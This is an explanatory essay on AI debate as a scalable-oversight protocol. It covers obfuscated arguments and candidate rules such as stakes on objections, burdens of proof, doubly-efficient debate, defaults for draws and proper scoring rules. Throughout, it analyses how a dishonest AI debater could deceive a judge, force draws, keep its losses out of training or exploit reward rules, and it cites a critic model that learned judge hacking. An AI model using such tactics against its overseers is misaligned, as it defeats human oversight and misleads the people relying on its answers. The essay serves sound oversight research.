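The closest thing to a published version of this rule is a reader's comment on Barnes and Christiano's post. The reader's first reaction to their finding was that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opposing argument is obfuscated. The reader was unsure about the idea and admitted to not knowing enough physics to see why the flaws were so hard to find.

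This version is attractive because the judge doesn't need a new power. The judge treats "My opponent's argument is obfuscated" like any other claim, with subclaims that the other side can attack.

Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion, such as a physicist's feeling that an approach is messy, might be hard to justify in a debate. In an example she gave Filan, one debater says that breaking a physics problem down by conservation of energy is more likely to give the right answer than breaking it down by forces. The debater has no logical argument for this, only the experience of trying a lot of problems. The other debater replies that they have tried a lot of problems too and forces worked better, and the judge can't check either debater's experience.

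To settle this, the debaters would need detailed track records, which an efficient model won't have stored. More generally, Barnes thought debate probably works badly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from step-by-step reasoning. An expert's suspicion of an obfuscated argument often comes from such patterns.

Barnes suggested that another technique, imitative generalization, might fill the gap. Its developers would search for a written guide to a subject that people find plausible in advance and that helps them get the right answers on known data. A guide to mechanics might record which ways of breaking down a problem tend to go wrong, and a debater could then cite it to the judge instead of appealing to experience. In 2021 she told Filan that she knew of no version that seemed likely to work in practice. The hard part was finding a form for the guide that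 people can read and a computer can improve as easily as it trains a neural network.

A debate about obfuscation can also be obfuscated, because the side accused of obfuscation has to argue that its case is sound and open to inspection, and it can obfuscate that argument too. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay that tries to justify debate without relying on trees of subclaims, makes an assumption that would stop this regress, which is that every bad argument has an explanation of why it's bad, and that the same holds for bad objections, bad replies to objections, and so on.

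Obfuscated arguments technically satisfy this assumption. There is a good explanation of why the argument with 1,024 leaves fails, which is that one particular leaf is false, but nobody can find that leaf. For a checkability objection to work, a debater must be able to find the explanation and a judge must be able to follow it. Defending the claim that an argument is of a kind whose errors can't be found must also be easier than locating the error. Finally, a dishonest debater must not be able to give an equally convincing account of why a good argument is bad.

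### Factoring, pipes and icebergs

That holds in the debate about RSA-2048. The honest debater can explain that finding the false subclaim would mean factoring the number, a famous kind of problem that many capable people have worked on without finding a fast method. Nobody has proved that no fast method exists, but the judge only needs to know that the debaters don't have one. The same objection fails against the proof behind the primality test, where a mistake would be much easier to find. The judge can uphold the first objection and dismiss the second using facts about factoring and primality testing that come from outside the debate.

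The objection clearly succeeds in this example, but it adds little, because the judge could probably just read the whole honest proof and would then not need a ruling on the other argument. The objection matters more when neither side has an argument the judge can check from start to finish.

Barnes and colleagues describe a case of that kind from 2019, in which Barnes played both debaters. The question was how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction it had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any correct argument for different distances would therefore have to involve energy loss. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which says that, at a constant height, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would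 go further. But the principle assumes that no energy is lost, so the argument had to be wrong. Barnes, as the honest debater, was pretty sure of this but couldn't point to the faulty step.

A checkability objection backed by independent evidence fits this case well. The honest debater would say that the argument contains an error, because its conclusion would permit perpetual motion, but that neither side can find it. This might well convince a judge. Barnes and colleagues considered relying on the perpetual motion argument but were reluctant, because the judge would have to weigh two large arguments against each other. They wanted the judge to settle a debate by ruling on one very small claim, which they thought was more likely to keep working in subjects the judge doesn't understand. An objection of this kind therefore gives up part of what made debate attractive, even when it leads the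 judge to the right answer.

With the iceberg problems, the honest debater had neither kind of support because both sides made the same kinds of claim. In the honest trees that Barnes and Christiano drew, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96% confidence. If the judge has no other evidence, they will be about equally likely to uphold the objection whether or not the mistake exists.

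### Meta-debate, recursion payments and cross-examination

Barnes and her co-authors had already built three devices that resemble an objection that an argument cannot be checked. Each countered a different trick, and each relies on the honest debater knowing more than they do in an obfuscated debate.

Meta-debate deals with arguments whose claims are each correct but misleading together. An honest debater who has to attack a single claim can't find a wrong one. Barnes and Christiano therefore attached an extra question to every argument: given everything the two sides have claimed in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can choose this question as the next topic and explain why the claims don't support the opponent's answer.

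Like a checkability objection, meta-debate targets the argument as a whole, but an obfuscated argument passes its test. In the logic example, the claims "A" and "if A, then F" do support F, but one of them is false. Meta-debate could include a second question, such as whether the opponent could have found an error if there was one. That question would amount to a checkability objection, and the debaters would need a way to answer it.

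A related rule lets the honest debater at least state the difficulty exactly. In the 2020 version, debaters could give probabilities, and each answer could depend on the opponent's earlier ones. An honest debater who knows that claim A or claim B is false, but not which, can give A a 50% chance of being true and then give B a 0% chance assuming A is true. The debater has then stated that A and B can't both be true, but hasn't given the judge a reason to believe it. The reader who suggested a debate about obfuscation had noticed this in one of the physics trees, where the honest debater's probabilities were what someone would write if they knew only that the conclusion was false. A dishonest debater can give the same sort of probabilities for a sound argument by pretending to know that its conclusion is false.

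Recursion payments discourage stalling. If a debater can choose the next topic without losing points, a dishonest one can return to the same question repeatedly or pick something irrelevant that will end in a draw. Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give up the points. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater chooses the next topic, and if both are, one of them is selected at random to choose.

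Barnes told Filan that this should favour honesty because a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can take the penalty several times, reach the mistake, and recover the penalties by winning. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument takes the same penalties but finds no mistake, so it can't recover them.

An obfuscated argument leaves the honest debater guessing where the error is. Suppose, for illustration, that a debater pays 0.05 for each choice and receives 1 for reaching a false leaf and nothing for reaching a true one. Going down ten levels costs 0.5, so a debater who knows where the false leaf is ends up 0.5 ahead. A debater who has to guess at every level has about a 0.1% chance of reaching the only false leaf among 1,024, so they can expect to lose almost the whole 0.5 and do better not to pay. The payments separate debaters who can locate an error from those who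 can't, but neither side can locate the error in an obfuscated argument.

Cross-examination deals with words that change meaning within an argument. Barnes and colleagues describe a general pattern in which a debater claims X and claims that X implies the answer, but X is true only on one reading and implies the answer only on another.

A dishonest debater might argue that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The honest debater asks an earlier copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If it means only the ice, the ice's displacement may well increase, but that doesn't show that the total displacement does, so the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks, because the air escapes instead of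 sinking. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Unless the dishonest debater refuses to answer, every reply exposes one of the claims to attack.

When asked which is false, "A" or "if A, then F", a truthful copy of the debater who built the logic example will say that it doesn't know. A lying copy will say that both are true, and so will every other copy. There is no contradiction to show, because "A" means the same thing throughout.

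Cross-examination looks much more powerful in theory. Barnes and colleagues showed that it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Their proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false leaf.

### Making the objector pay

Unlike recursion payments, a charge for making the checkability objection would only require the honest debater to be confident that there is an error, not to know where it is. A possible rule, with invented numbers, shows when this could work.

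Say that an objection is valid if the argument really does contain a hidden error, and false if the argument is sound. The objector wins 1 if the judge upholds the objection and pays c if the judge dismisses it. If the judge upholds it with probability r, the objector can expect to gain

r − (1 − r)c

which is positive when c is less than r/(1 − r). Suppose the judge upholds 60% of valid objections and 30% of false ones. Valid objections then pay as long as c is below 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and false ones as long as c is below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Any stake between 0.43 and 1.5 deters false objections and keeps valid ones worthwhile:

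| Stake c | Expected gain from a false objection | Expected gain from a valid objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | +0.16 | +0.52 |
| 1 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| 2 | −1.10 | −0.20 |

Requiring a stake works better than letting debaters object without one. Without a stake, dishonest debaters object to every sound argument, and the judge wrongly upholds 30% of those objections. With a stake of 1, dishonest debaters stop objecting, while honest debaters still object and win 60% of the time. The stake helps because the debaters' private knowledge now affects who objects, even though the judge is no better at telling the arguments apart.

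A stake can deter one kind of objection without deterring the other only because the judge upholds them at different rates, 30% and 60%. If the judge upheld both kinds 45% of the time, both would stop being worthwhile at the same stake, about 0.82. A lower stake would attract both kinds and a higher one would deter both. The iceberg debates seem to be close to this case, and the RSA-2048 debate is far from it.

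The calculation also assumes that a debater who doesn't object gets nothing. A debater who is about to lose is worse off than that and will take risks. A reader of the 2019 write-up made this point about one of its untested rules. Under that rule, a debater could accuse the opponent of changing the meaning of a term, and would win if a teammate then picked the right answer out of two. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so a dishonest team should make the accusation whenever its chance of convincing the judge falls below 50%. The reader concluded that a baseless challenge should have only a tiny chance of success. Barnes and colleagues had noticed that ordinary objections create the same incentive, because a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding.

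Suppose that losing the debate scores −1 and that both kinds of objector would lose if they kept quiet. With a stake of 1, a false objection has an expected result of −0.40, which is better than a certain −1, so the dishonest debater objects. To deter them, the total penalty for a failed objection, including the lost debate, has to be above 1.3/0.7, or about 1.86. Valid objections remain worthwhile up to 1.6/0.4 = 4. Stakes between these two limits work, but this range doesn't overlap with the first one, so someone who set the stake without considering debaters who would otherwise lose would get it wrong.

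A successful stake could also undermine itself. If only honest debaters object, a judge who understands the rule will conclude that any objection is probably valid and uphold it. False objections then succeed too, so dishonest debaters start making them again. Barnes and colleagues ran into this kind of circularity in 2019. How the judge should interpret an objection depends on when debaters choose to object, which depends on how the judge will interpret it. To keep the stake working, the judge would have to rule on the reasons given and ignore the debater's willingness to bet on them.

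*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) suggests something similar for debates in which one model proposes a solution to a competition maths problem, another criticizes it, and a judge rules on the solution. After the critic learned to condemn correct solutions too, the researchers suggested penalizing it heavily whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. They had not yet tested this and did not know whether such patches would produce a robust protocol or only lead to subtler failures.

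Penalizing critics for spurious objections would protect only some true arguments from the objection that nobody can check them. To show that this objection is spurious, the proposer has to show how to check the argument. A proposer with a short proof can do so, and the critic is penalized. If a true argument really is too long for anyone to check, the proposer can't prove the objection wrong, so the critic can make it without risk.

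## Placing the burden of proof on the longer argument

A burden of proof on the longer argument would let the judge decide a debate even if neither side has exposed an error. The judge compares the two arguments, and the longer one loses unless the debater who made it has shown that its steps hold. Nobody seems to have proposed this exact rule for AI debate, so it is best treated as a possible rule. Several published protocols come close to its strictest version, which requires a debater to write out the entire argument.

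The case for the rule is that each step in an argument is another chance for error. When two arguments reach opposite conclusions, at least one is unsound, and their lengths are some evidence of which. For example, if each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 10-step argument is sound about 90% of the time and a 100-step argument about 37% of the time. If exactly one of them is sound, it is the shorter one about 94% of the time.

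This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a dishonest debater can construct an argument in which they are not. In the logic example with 1,024 leaves, each leaf taken alone is almost certainly true. If the leaves were independent, there would be a 37% chance that all of them were true, but the construction guarantees that one is false. The judge would be right to distrust the argument for its length, but would still overestimate the chance that every leaf is true.

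The calculation also assumes that the argument needs every step. Suppose the side with the 100-step argument adds two more 100-step proofs of the same conclusion, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one proof is sound rises from 37% to 75%, although the argument is three times as long. A sensible rule would therefore count only the steps whose failure would undermine the conclusion. Li and colleagues go further by ignoring length and measuring how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims.

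### Three ways to measure length

The judge could count the words a debater speaks, the subclaims a debater states, or the steps in the argument once every subclaim has been expanded into pieces the judge can check. These measures can disagree about which argument is longer, as they do in the debate about whether RSA-2048 has prime factors:

| Measure | Honest argument | Dishonest argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
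| Words spoken | The result of a test and a proof that the test works | Two short sentences |
| Subclaims stated at the start | Two, plus the test result | Two |
| Steps when fully expanded | A short proof and about 2,000 squarings of 617-digit numbers | A check of every possible factor up to the square root, a count with 309 digits |

The honest argument is longer by the first two measures, so they put the burden of proof on the honest debater. Only the third puts it on the dishonest debater. But expanding the dishonest argument is impractical, so the judge has to estimate how long it would be, and the debaters can argue about the estimate. The length is easy to estimate for factoring and much harder for the iceberg problems.

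The expanded length also depends on what the judge accepts as one step. The honest calculation has about 2,000 steps if the judge trusts a computer to square a large number, but nearly 800 million, not counting the divisions, if the judge trusts only single-digit multiplication. The debaters would need to agree on what counts as one step before they started.

Debaters can manipulate the first two measures. The 2019 rules limited both sides to the same small number of claims and the same number of characters, so an honest argument and an obfuscated one could be the same length at the start. If the judge counts all the subclaims stated during the debate, a debater can lengthen the opponent's argument by asking for support for each part of it, which shifts the burden of proof onto the side that answers questions properly.

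A debater who only denies the other side's conclusion needs almost no argument. If the rule compares lengths, this debater never bears the burden of proof, and any claim that needs a long argument loses to a bare denial. To prevent this, the rule would have to require both sides to defend an answer of their own. Even then, the dishonest debater could pick the false answer with the shortest plausible defence.

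### Writing out the whole argument

The strict form of the burden requires the debater to write out the expanded argument, so no one has to estimate its length. The debater must support each subclaim that the judge can't check directly, continuing until only claims the judge can check remain, and loses if they can't finish.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved how well this can work. They treat the argument as a computation with T steps, some of which call for a human judgement, such as whether a study has an obvious methodological flaw. The debaters can predict what people would say, while the judge can ask a real person. The basic protocol is short:

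1. Alice writes out every step.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier ones it directly depends on, asks a person at most one question, and rules for Alice if the step is right and for Bob if it is wrong.

If solving the problem without a debate takes T steps, the honest debater does work proportional to at most T log T, which is only a little more. The number of human judgements stays fixed however large T is. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power, whereas the 2018 proof gave the honest debater unlimited power too. The name "doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work.

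An obfuscated argument fails under these rules because Bob can test every step himself. If Alice has made a mistake anywhere, he finds it by working through the whole text, so finding nothing is strong evidence that she hasn't made one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on this after training, when no human takes part and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

The strict burden puts the extra work on the debaters. Suppose an argument is a tree twenty levels deep in which every claim splits into two, so it has 2^20 leaves, or about a million. Under the strict burden, Alice has to write all of them and Bob has to check them, while a recursive debate follows one path of 20 steps. If each leaf or step takes 100 words, that is about 105 million words compared with 2,000, and training needs a great many debates.

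A shorter transcript doesn't remove this work. In another version of the protocol, Alice gives only the state of the computation at its midpoint, and Bob chooses which half to examine next. The judge sees just a few states, but Bob can choose correctly only because he has run the whole computation himself. This is again the prime-counting game from 2018, with the condition that the honest debater is able to do the counting.

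Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work separately from the debaters'. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the value at every gate of a circuit, the network of simple logical operations that computes the answer. Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, the value at that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, while Alice writes a million. The judge can therefore handle a very long argument if the debaters write it out and search it for errors. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how much the judge would have to read if their power were limited.

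### When people disagree about a step

In many arguments, competent people would disagree on the answers to some of the questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe a version in which Alice predicts the probability of each human answer. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and states a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

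This version works only if small errors in the predicted probabilities have a limited effect on the conclusion. An average over a large population meets this condition because a few wrong answers barely change it, but a single wrong answer flips whether the number of people answering yes is odd or even. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the condition with a number K. If every probability is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer is off by less than K times that amount.

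The number of human judgements now grows with K² and still doesn't depend on T, but it can be very large. With K = 1 and the constants printed in the protocol, settling one challenge takes a sample of about 20 million human judgements. Those constants suit the proof, and nobody has tuned them for practical use. The protocol also guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, so in practice users would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

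### The limit of full write-ups

In 2020, a reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested a simpler version of the strict burden. Each debater would first write a detailed argument in language the judge could understand, then read the opponent's. During the debate, they could quote short passages from each other's text. If the honest debater quoted a passage and called it unsupported, the dishonest debater would have to reply with the sentences that supported it. The honest debater would always find a contradiction or an unsupported statement.

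Barnes replied that this works, but only for questions where the argument is short enough for the debaters to write out in full. That restricts debate to the class MA instead of PSPACE. She added that the suggestion was close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice.

Suppose Alice claims that she can force a win in ten moves of a game where her opponent, Bob, has 30 possible replies to each move. The limit excludes her full justification, which would have to cover every sequence of replies, about 590 trillion in all. In a recursive debate the judge watches just one game, but Bob may be unable to find the reply that refutes her plan without searching through those sequences.

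If the debaters can write out their arguments in full, they may hardly need a debate. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that with enough computing power to check every step, both sides could write out their proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human checker look for flaws. The strict burden of proof gives up most of what recursion was supposed to add, but it provides a guarantee that recursion can't provide for obfuscated arguments.

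### Why the version for humans can be so much longer

The honest debater may be unable to meet the strict burden even when it can reach the answer quickly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the research on doubly-efficient debate, explains why, starting from the extended Church–Turing thesis, the widely held conjecture that a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever an AI system does are both computations, so on this view any argument the system can follow has a version in human-sized steps that is only polynomially longer.

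Even a polynomial increase in length can make an argument far too long. If the number of steps in the human version is the cube of the number in the AI version, an argument that takes the system 10,000 steps becomes a trillion steps long. In the post's example, a model applies a learned rule of thumb in a few steps, but a justification that people could check might be about as long as the model's training data.

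Recursion was meant to avoid this expansion. If the AI version has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps a human can judge, the full human version has a million. In a two-stage debate, Alice writes the 1,000 AI steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in all.

An obfuscated argument removes this saving. If one of the 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob has to expand them all, which brings the total back to a million. The strict burden and the recursive debate then require the same amount of work, which is more than the honest debater can do.

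The post also considers putting pressure on a debater who makes short claims about hard questions by testing whether she can answer such questions at all. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob could multiply two new primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes, and if the copy guesses wrong, he can prove it by showing them. If she can answer such questions only when Bob can't check her, the judge has a reason to distrust the answers in her transcript.

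The test works only if Bob can make up problems whose answers he knows and that Alice can't tell from the real ones. This is easy with products of primes. But with some puzzles, such as the ones Bitcoin miners solve, making up a typical puzzle along with its solution is as hard as solving one. A commenter asked why Alice couldn't answer the test question with "I don't know". The reply was that her failure would count as evidence only if the two problems were known to be similarly difficult, and that nobody had found a useful way to formalize this.

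### Formal proof and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians can sometimes meet the strict burden in full by writing a proof that a computer can check. Proof assistants such as Lean accept a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. The proof's length hardly matters to the judge, because a small trusted program checks all of it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized their own theorem about disagreeing humans in Lean. The Lean version differs from the printed protocol in a few details, including the constants, and they tell readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version. A reader who doubts the arithmetic can therefore rely on that version without having to find the error or take their word for it.

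A true argument can fail to meet the burden of proof because it is too long to check fully, as happened with the proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of cannonballs. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and roughly three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations.

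Hales then started a project called Flyspeck to produce a version of the proof that a computer could check completely. He and about twenty collaborators finished it in 2014 and published their account in 2017. Under a strict burden of proof, a true theorem would have counted as unproven for sixteen years. A judge who needed only 90% confidence would have accepted the theorem on the referees' report.

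The case also supports the rule, because the referees' refusal to certify the proof gave Hales a reason to write one that a machine could check. A penalty in debate training is supposed to have the same effect. But writing a checkable proof of this one theorem took a team more than a decade, and a debater in training would need to produce checkable arguments often and with few resources.

Formal proof also covers only what the debaters can state formally. In the debate about water squirting from two pipes, a dishonest debater could give a flawless formal derivation from Bernoulli's principle, and the judge would still have to decide whether its assumption of no energy loss fits the pipes. A good rule would let a debater meet the burden of proof on the mathematical subclaims with a formal proof and leave the other subclaims open.

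### Verified quotations

A debater can meet part of the burden in the same way when the dispute is about a text. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had language models debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if it matched, so the judge could tell that the debater had not invented it.

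With debate, human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% in the baseline without it, and model judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. These results are for the whole set-up, so they don't show how much the quotation check contributed. The models are also old now, and the stories were short enough for both debaters to know completely, so the experiment did not test arguments too long to search.

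Verifying a quotation shows only that the words occur in the text. They may not support the claim, and the debater may have left out a sentence that changes their meaning. The opposing debater has to find any such omission, which is easy in a short story but could be hard in a million lines of code. Quotation checks would still fit well with the 2020 proposal for full write-ups, because a program could confirm that each debater was quoting the other accurately.

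### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can train models to write arguments that are easier to check, instead of penalizing long ones afterward. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a strong model to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and a much weaker one to judge whether the solutions were correct. The strong model earned its reward by convincing the weaker model, with correct solutions in one role and incorrect solutions in the other. The researchers then retrained the weaker model on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

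As training progressed, the weaker model became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this carried over to human raters working under time pressure. But those raters got worse at judging the solutions written to deceive in the original experiment. A judge who can't tell which role produced a solution would therefore find the helpful ones easier to check but be worse at judging the deceptive ones.

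The checkable solutions were also correct less often than those from a model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and a second translate the finished solution into a form that is easier to verify. In the experiments, training was stable and solutions could become easier to follow without losing accuracy. The evidence for improved legibility is qualitative, and the paper leaves precise measurements with human readers to future work.

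A translator suits the strict burden because the original reasoning doesn't have to look like the argument shown to the judge. When the solver's answer is true but the translator fails, a better translation may succeed, but no amount of training helps if every translation is far too long. The published experiments involve problems whose solutions fit in a few lines, so they provide little evidence of how often every translation is too long.

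*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also points out that a low average error rate on a set of tasks is a weaker guarantee than a bound on false acceptance that holds for every strategy the other side might use. A checker could therefore look safer than it is if its errors are averaged over solutions that nobody tried to obfuscate.

### Burdens in competitive debate and persuasion

Competitive debaters usually assign burdens of proof by role. In American policy debate, the affirmative team argues for a proposal and the negative team argues against it. The affirmative has to prove its case, and in return it gets the last speech. Both teams have the same speaking time, and neither may introduce new arguments in the closing speeches, called rebuttals. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, recommends this format to AI researchers.

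The format also shows how debaters adapt to a limit on length. Speeches are timed, so many debaters read at around 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. In the high-school version, the affirmative has five minutes in its first rebuttal to answer thirteen minutes of speeches from the other side. If judges treat unanswered arguments as conceded, the negative benefits from making many arguments, even weak ones. A token limit in AI debate could create the same incentive, and debaters might compress their language in ways that make it hard for people to read.

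Two former competitive debaters replied that human formats are more useful for learning how debate fails than how to make it work. One of them, who now works on AI debate, pointed out that human debaters have to present their whole case in the opening speeches, which puts competitive debate on the same side of the MA limit as the 2020 write-up proposal. He suggested a related rule for free-form AI debates, requiring each side to state its full position at the start and later arguments to respond to something new.

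Economists have studied which arguments should be enough to persuade a listener with little time. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein consider five facts, each favouring one of two sides. The side favoured by at least three should win. The debaters know all five facts and can't forge any, but the listener can hear only two.

Suppose only one side speaks, and the listener accepts its case whenever it can show any two favourable facts. The listener is then wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those where the speaker has exactly two favourable facts. Glazer and Rubinstein reduce the number of wrong cases to four by dividing the five facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring both of the speaker's facts to come from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts can always meet this requirement.

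If one side shows a fact and the other then replies with one, the best rule reduces the number of mistakes to three. Under this rule, a fact that defeats one argument may not defeat another. The listener hears two facts under all these rules, and the number of mistakes depends entirely on which facts count as an adequate case or reply.

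## Defaulting to uncertainty when neither side can settle the question

A burden of proof turns every unresolved debate into a loss for someone. The judge could instead admit that the debate hasn't settled the question, but that can mean several things. The judge might declare a draw, reject the claim as unproven, go back to the probability they gave it before the debate, or abstain and leave the debate out of training. In this table, a win pays +1, a loss pays −1, and the judge gave the claim a 30% chance beforehand:

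| Default verdict | Pays the side defending the claim | Pays the other side | Tells someone who must act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw | 0 | 0 | The debate settled nothing |
| Rejection | −1 | +1 | Nobody has established the claim, though it may be true |
| Return to the prior | −0.4 | +0.4 | The claim still has a 30% chance |
| Abstention | No reward and no training update | No reward and no training update | Look for an answer elsewhere |

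(The payments for returning to the prior assume that a judge who ends at probability p pays the defender 2p − 1, so 100% pays +1 and 50% pays nothing.)

The defaults are easy to confuse because they are sometimes equivalent. Returning to the prior gives the same reward as a draw if the prior is 50%, and an abstention is also a draw if the training code records it as a reward of 0.

Someone who has to act on the answer can go badly wrong by treating an unresolved debate as a 50% chance that the claim is true. If the claim had a 1% chance of being true before the debate, they become fifty times as confident in it because nobody could check an argument about it.

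The effect of rejecting an unsettled claim depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim is "this plan is safe", rejecting it stops the plan. If the claim is "this plan is dangerous", a user who takes the rejection to mean the claim is false goes ahead, even though the debate was equally inconclusive.

Returning to the prior is correct only if debates over true and false claims are equally likely to end unresolved. If 20% of debates over true claims and 60% of debates over false ones end unresolved, an unresolved debate should lower a claim's probability from 50% to 25%. The prior may also be inaccurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate. They arranged for about half the judges to start with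 a false general belief about the topic. Before the debate, 41.3% chose the correct statement, and 57.6% did afterwards. If those debates had ended unresolved and the judges had returned to their priors, most would have gone back to a wrong answer.

### Why a draw favours the dishonest side

A draw treats both debaters alike, but training compares it with what each would otherwise have received. Suppose the judge picks the right side 80% of the time. The dishonest debater can expect

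0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A draw pays 0, so forcing one gains the dishonest debater 0.6 and costs the honest debater the same amount.

The gain from forcing a draw is larger when the judge is more accurate. If the judge is right with probability a, the gain is 2a − 1, or 0.9 at 95% accuracy. Even if a failed attempt always loses the debate, trying is worthwhile at 80% accuracy whenever it succeeds more than 40% of the time.

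Barnes and colleagues wrote that debaters could force a draw by delaying the debate, creating confusion or making arguments too long for either side to understand. They suspected that cross-examination might introduce new ways to force one. A reader of their write-up suggested allowing ties because some questions, such as whether viruses are alive, are too vague to have a right answer. The reader expected that this might produce many uninformative ties, with users changing their minds only on very easy questions. Users also can't tell from a tie alone whether the question was vague, the evidence was balanced or one side obfuscated.

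If each side lost 0.6 for a draw, the dishonest debater would gain nothing by forcing one, but the honest debater would end up 1.2 below what they expect from an ordinary debate. The game would also no longer be zero-sum, so both debaters could gain by agreeing on an answer, whether or not it was true.

If the judge instead rejects unresolved claims by default, a dishonest debater defending a false claim gains nothing from obfuscating, but one attacking a true claim raises its reward from an expected −0.6 to +1 by leaving the debate unresolved. If the judge abstains, obfuscating earns no direct reward, but a dishonest debater can keep losses out of the training data by obfuscating whenever it expects to lose. Training then never corrects its dishonesty in the debates where correction matters most.

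### Charging for a draw, or checking at random

Two rules might make forced draws less attractive. One penalizes the side that introduced the material nobody can resolve. If that side's payoff is -c and the other side's is c, the dishonest debater stops gaining from obfuscation once c exceeds 0.6. With c = 0 the rule gives an ordinary draw, and with c = 1 it is a burden of proof.

An honest debater whose true argument is too long to check receives the same penalty, and the dishonest debater can try to make this happen. A recursive debate records who wrote each subclaim, so the judge knows whom to penalize, but the other side may have steered the debate to that subclaim. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which contested objection to pursue, to make the test conservative. With a penalty c in place, that debater would target the hardest part of the honest argument and gain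 c when the debate stalled.

Alternatively, the judge could declare a draw but send a randomly chosen share q of drawn debates to a more expensive check, such as an expert panel or an experiment. If the check always finds the right answer and the winner and loser get the usual +1 and −1, the dishonest debater's expected score from a forced draw is −q. Deterring forced draws would require checking more than 60% of drawn debates.

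Higher stakes reduce the number of checks needed. If the side that loses the check forfeits 10 and the winner receives 10, checking just over 6% of draws is enough. If the check is right only 90% of the time, the share needed rises to 7.5%. Unlike a charge, this rule favours an honest debater with a long argument, who wins most of the checks.

The rule works only if a more demanding check exists. Someone could settle the debate about water squirting from two pipes by building the pipes, but no such test exists for a claim about the effects of a policy over fifty years. If debaters can tell which questions can be checked, a dishonest debater will obfuscate only on the others.

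### Paying debaters for accurate probabilities

Judges and debaters can also express degrees of doubt as probabilities, but the reward then has to change. Barnes and Christiano give an example in which a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, because 99.99% is closer whenever the claim turns out to be true. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

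Their solution is a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring forecasts so that debaters expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe. The logarithmic score is one example. A debater receives the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and everything else is negative:

| Outcome | Chance | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% |
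| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.020 | −0.0001 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 |
| Expected score | | −0.098 | −0.184 |

The exaggerator gains 0.02 in almost every debate and loses 5.3 in the rest, so the honest debater comes out 0.086 ahead on average. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters maximize their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

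The advantage shows up only over many debates. In 20 debates like this one, there is a 67% chance that every claim turns out true and the exaggerator scores higher in all of them.

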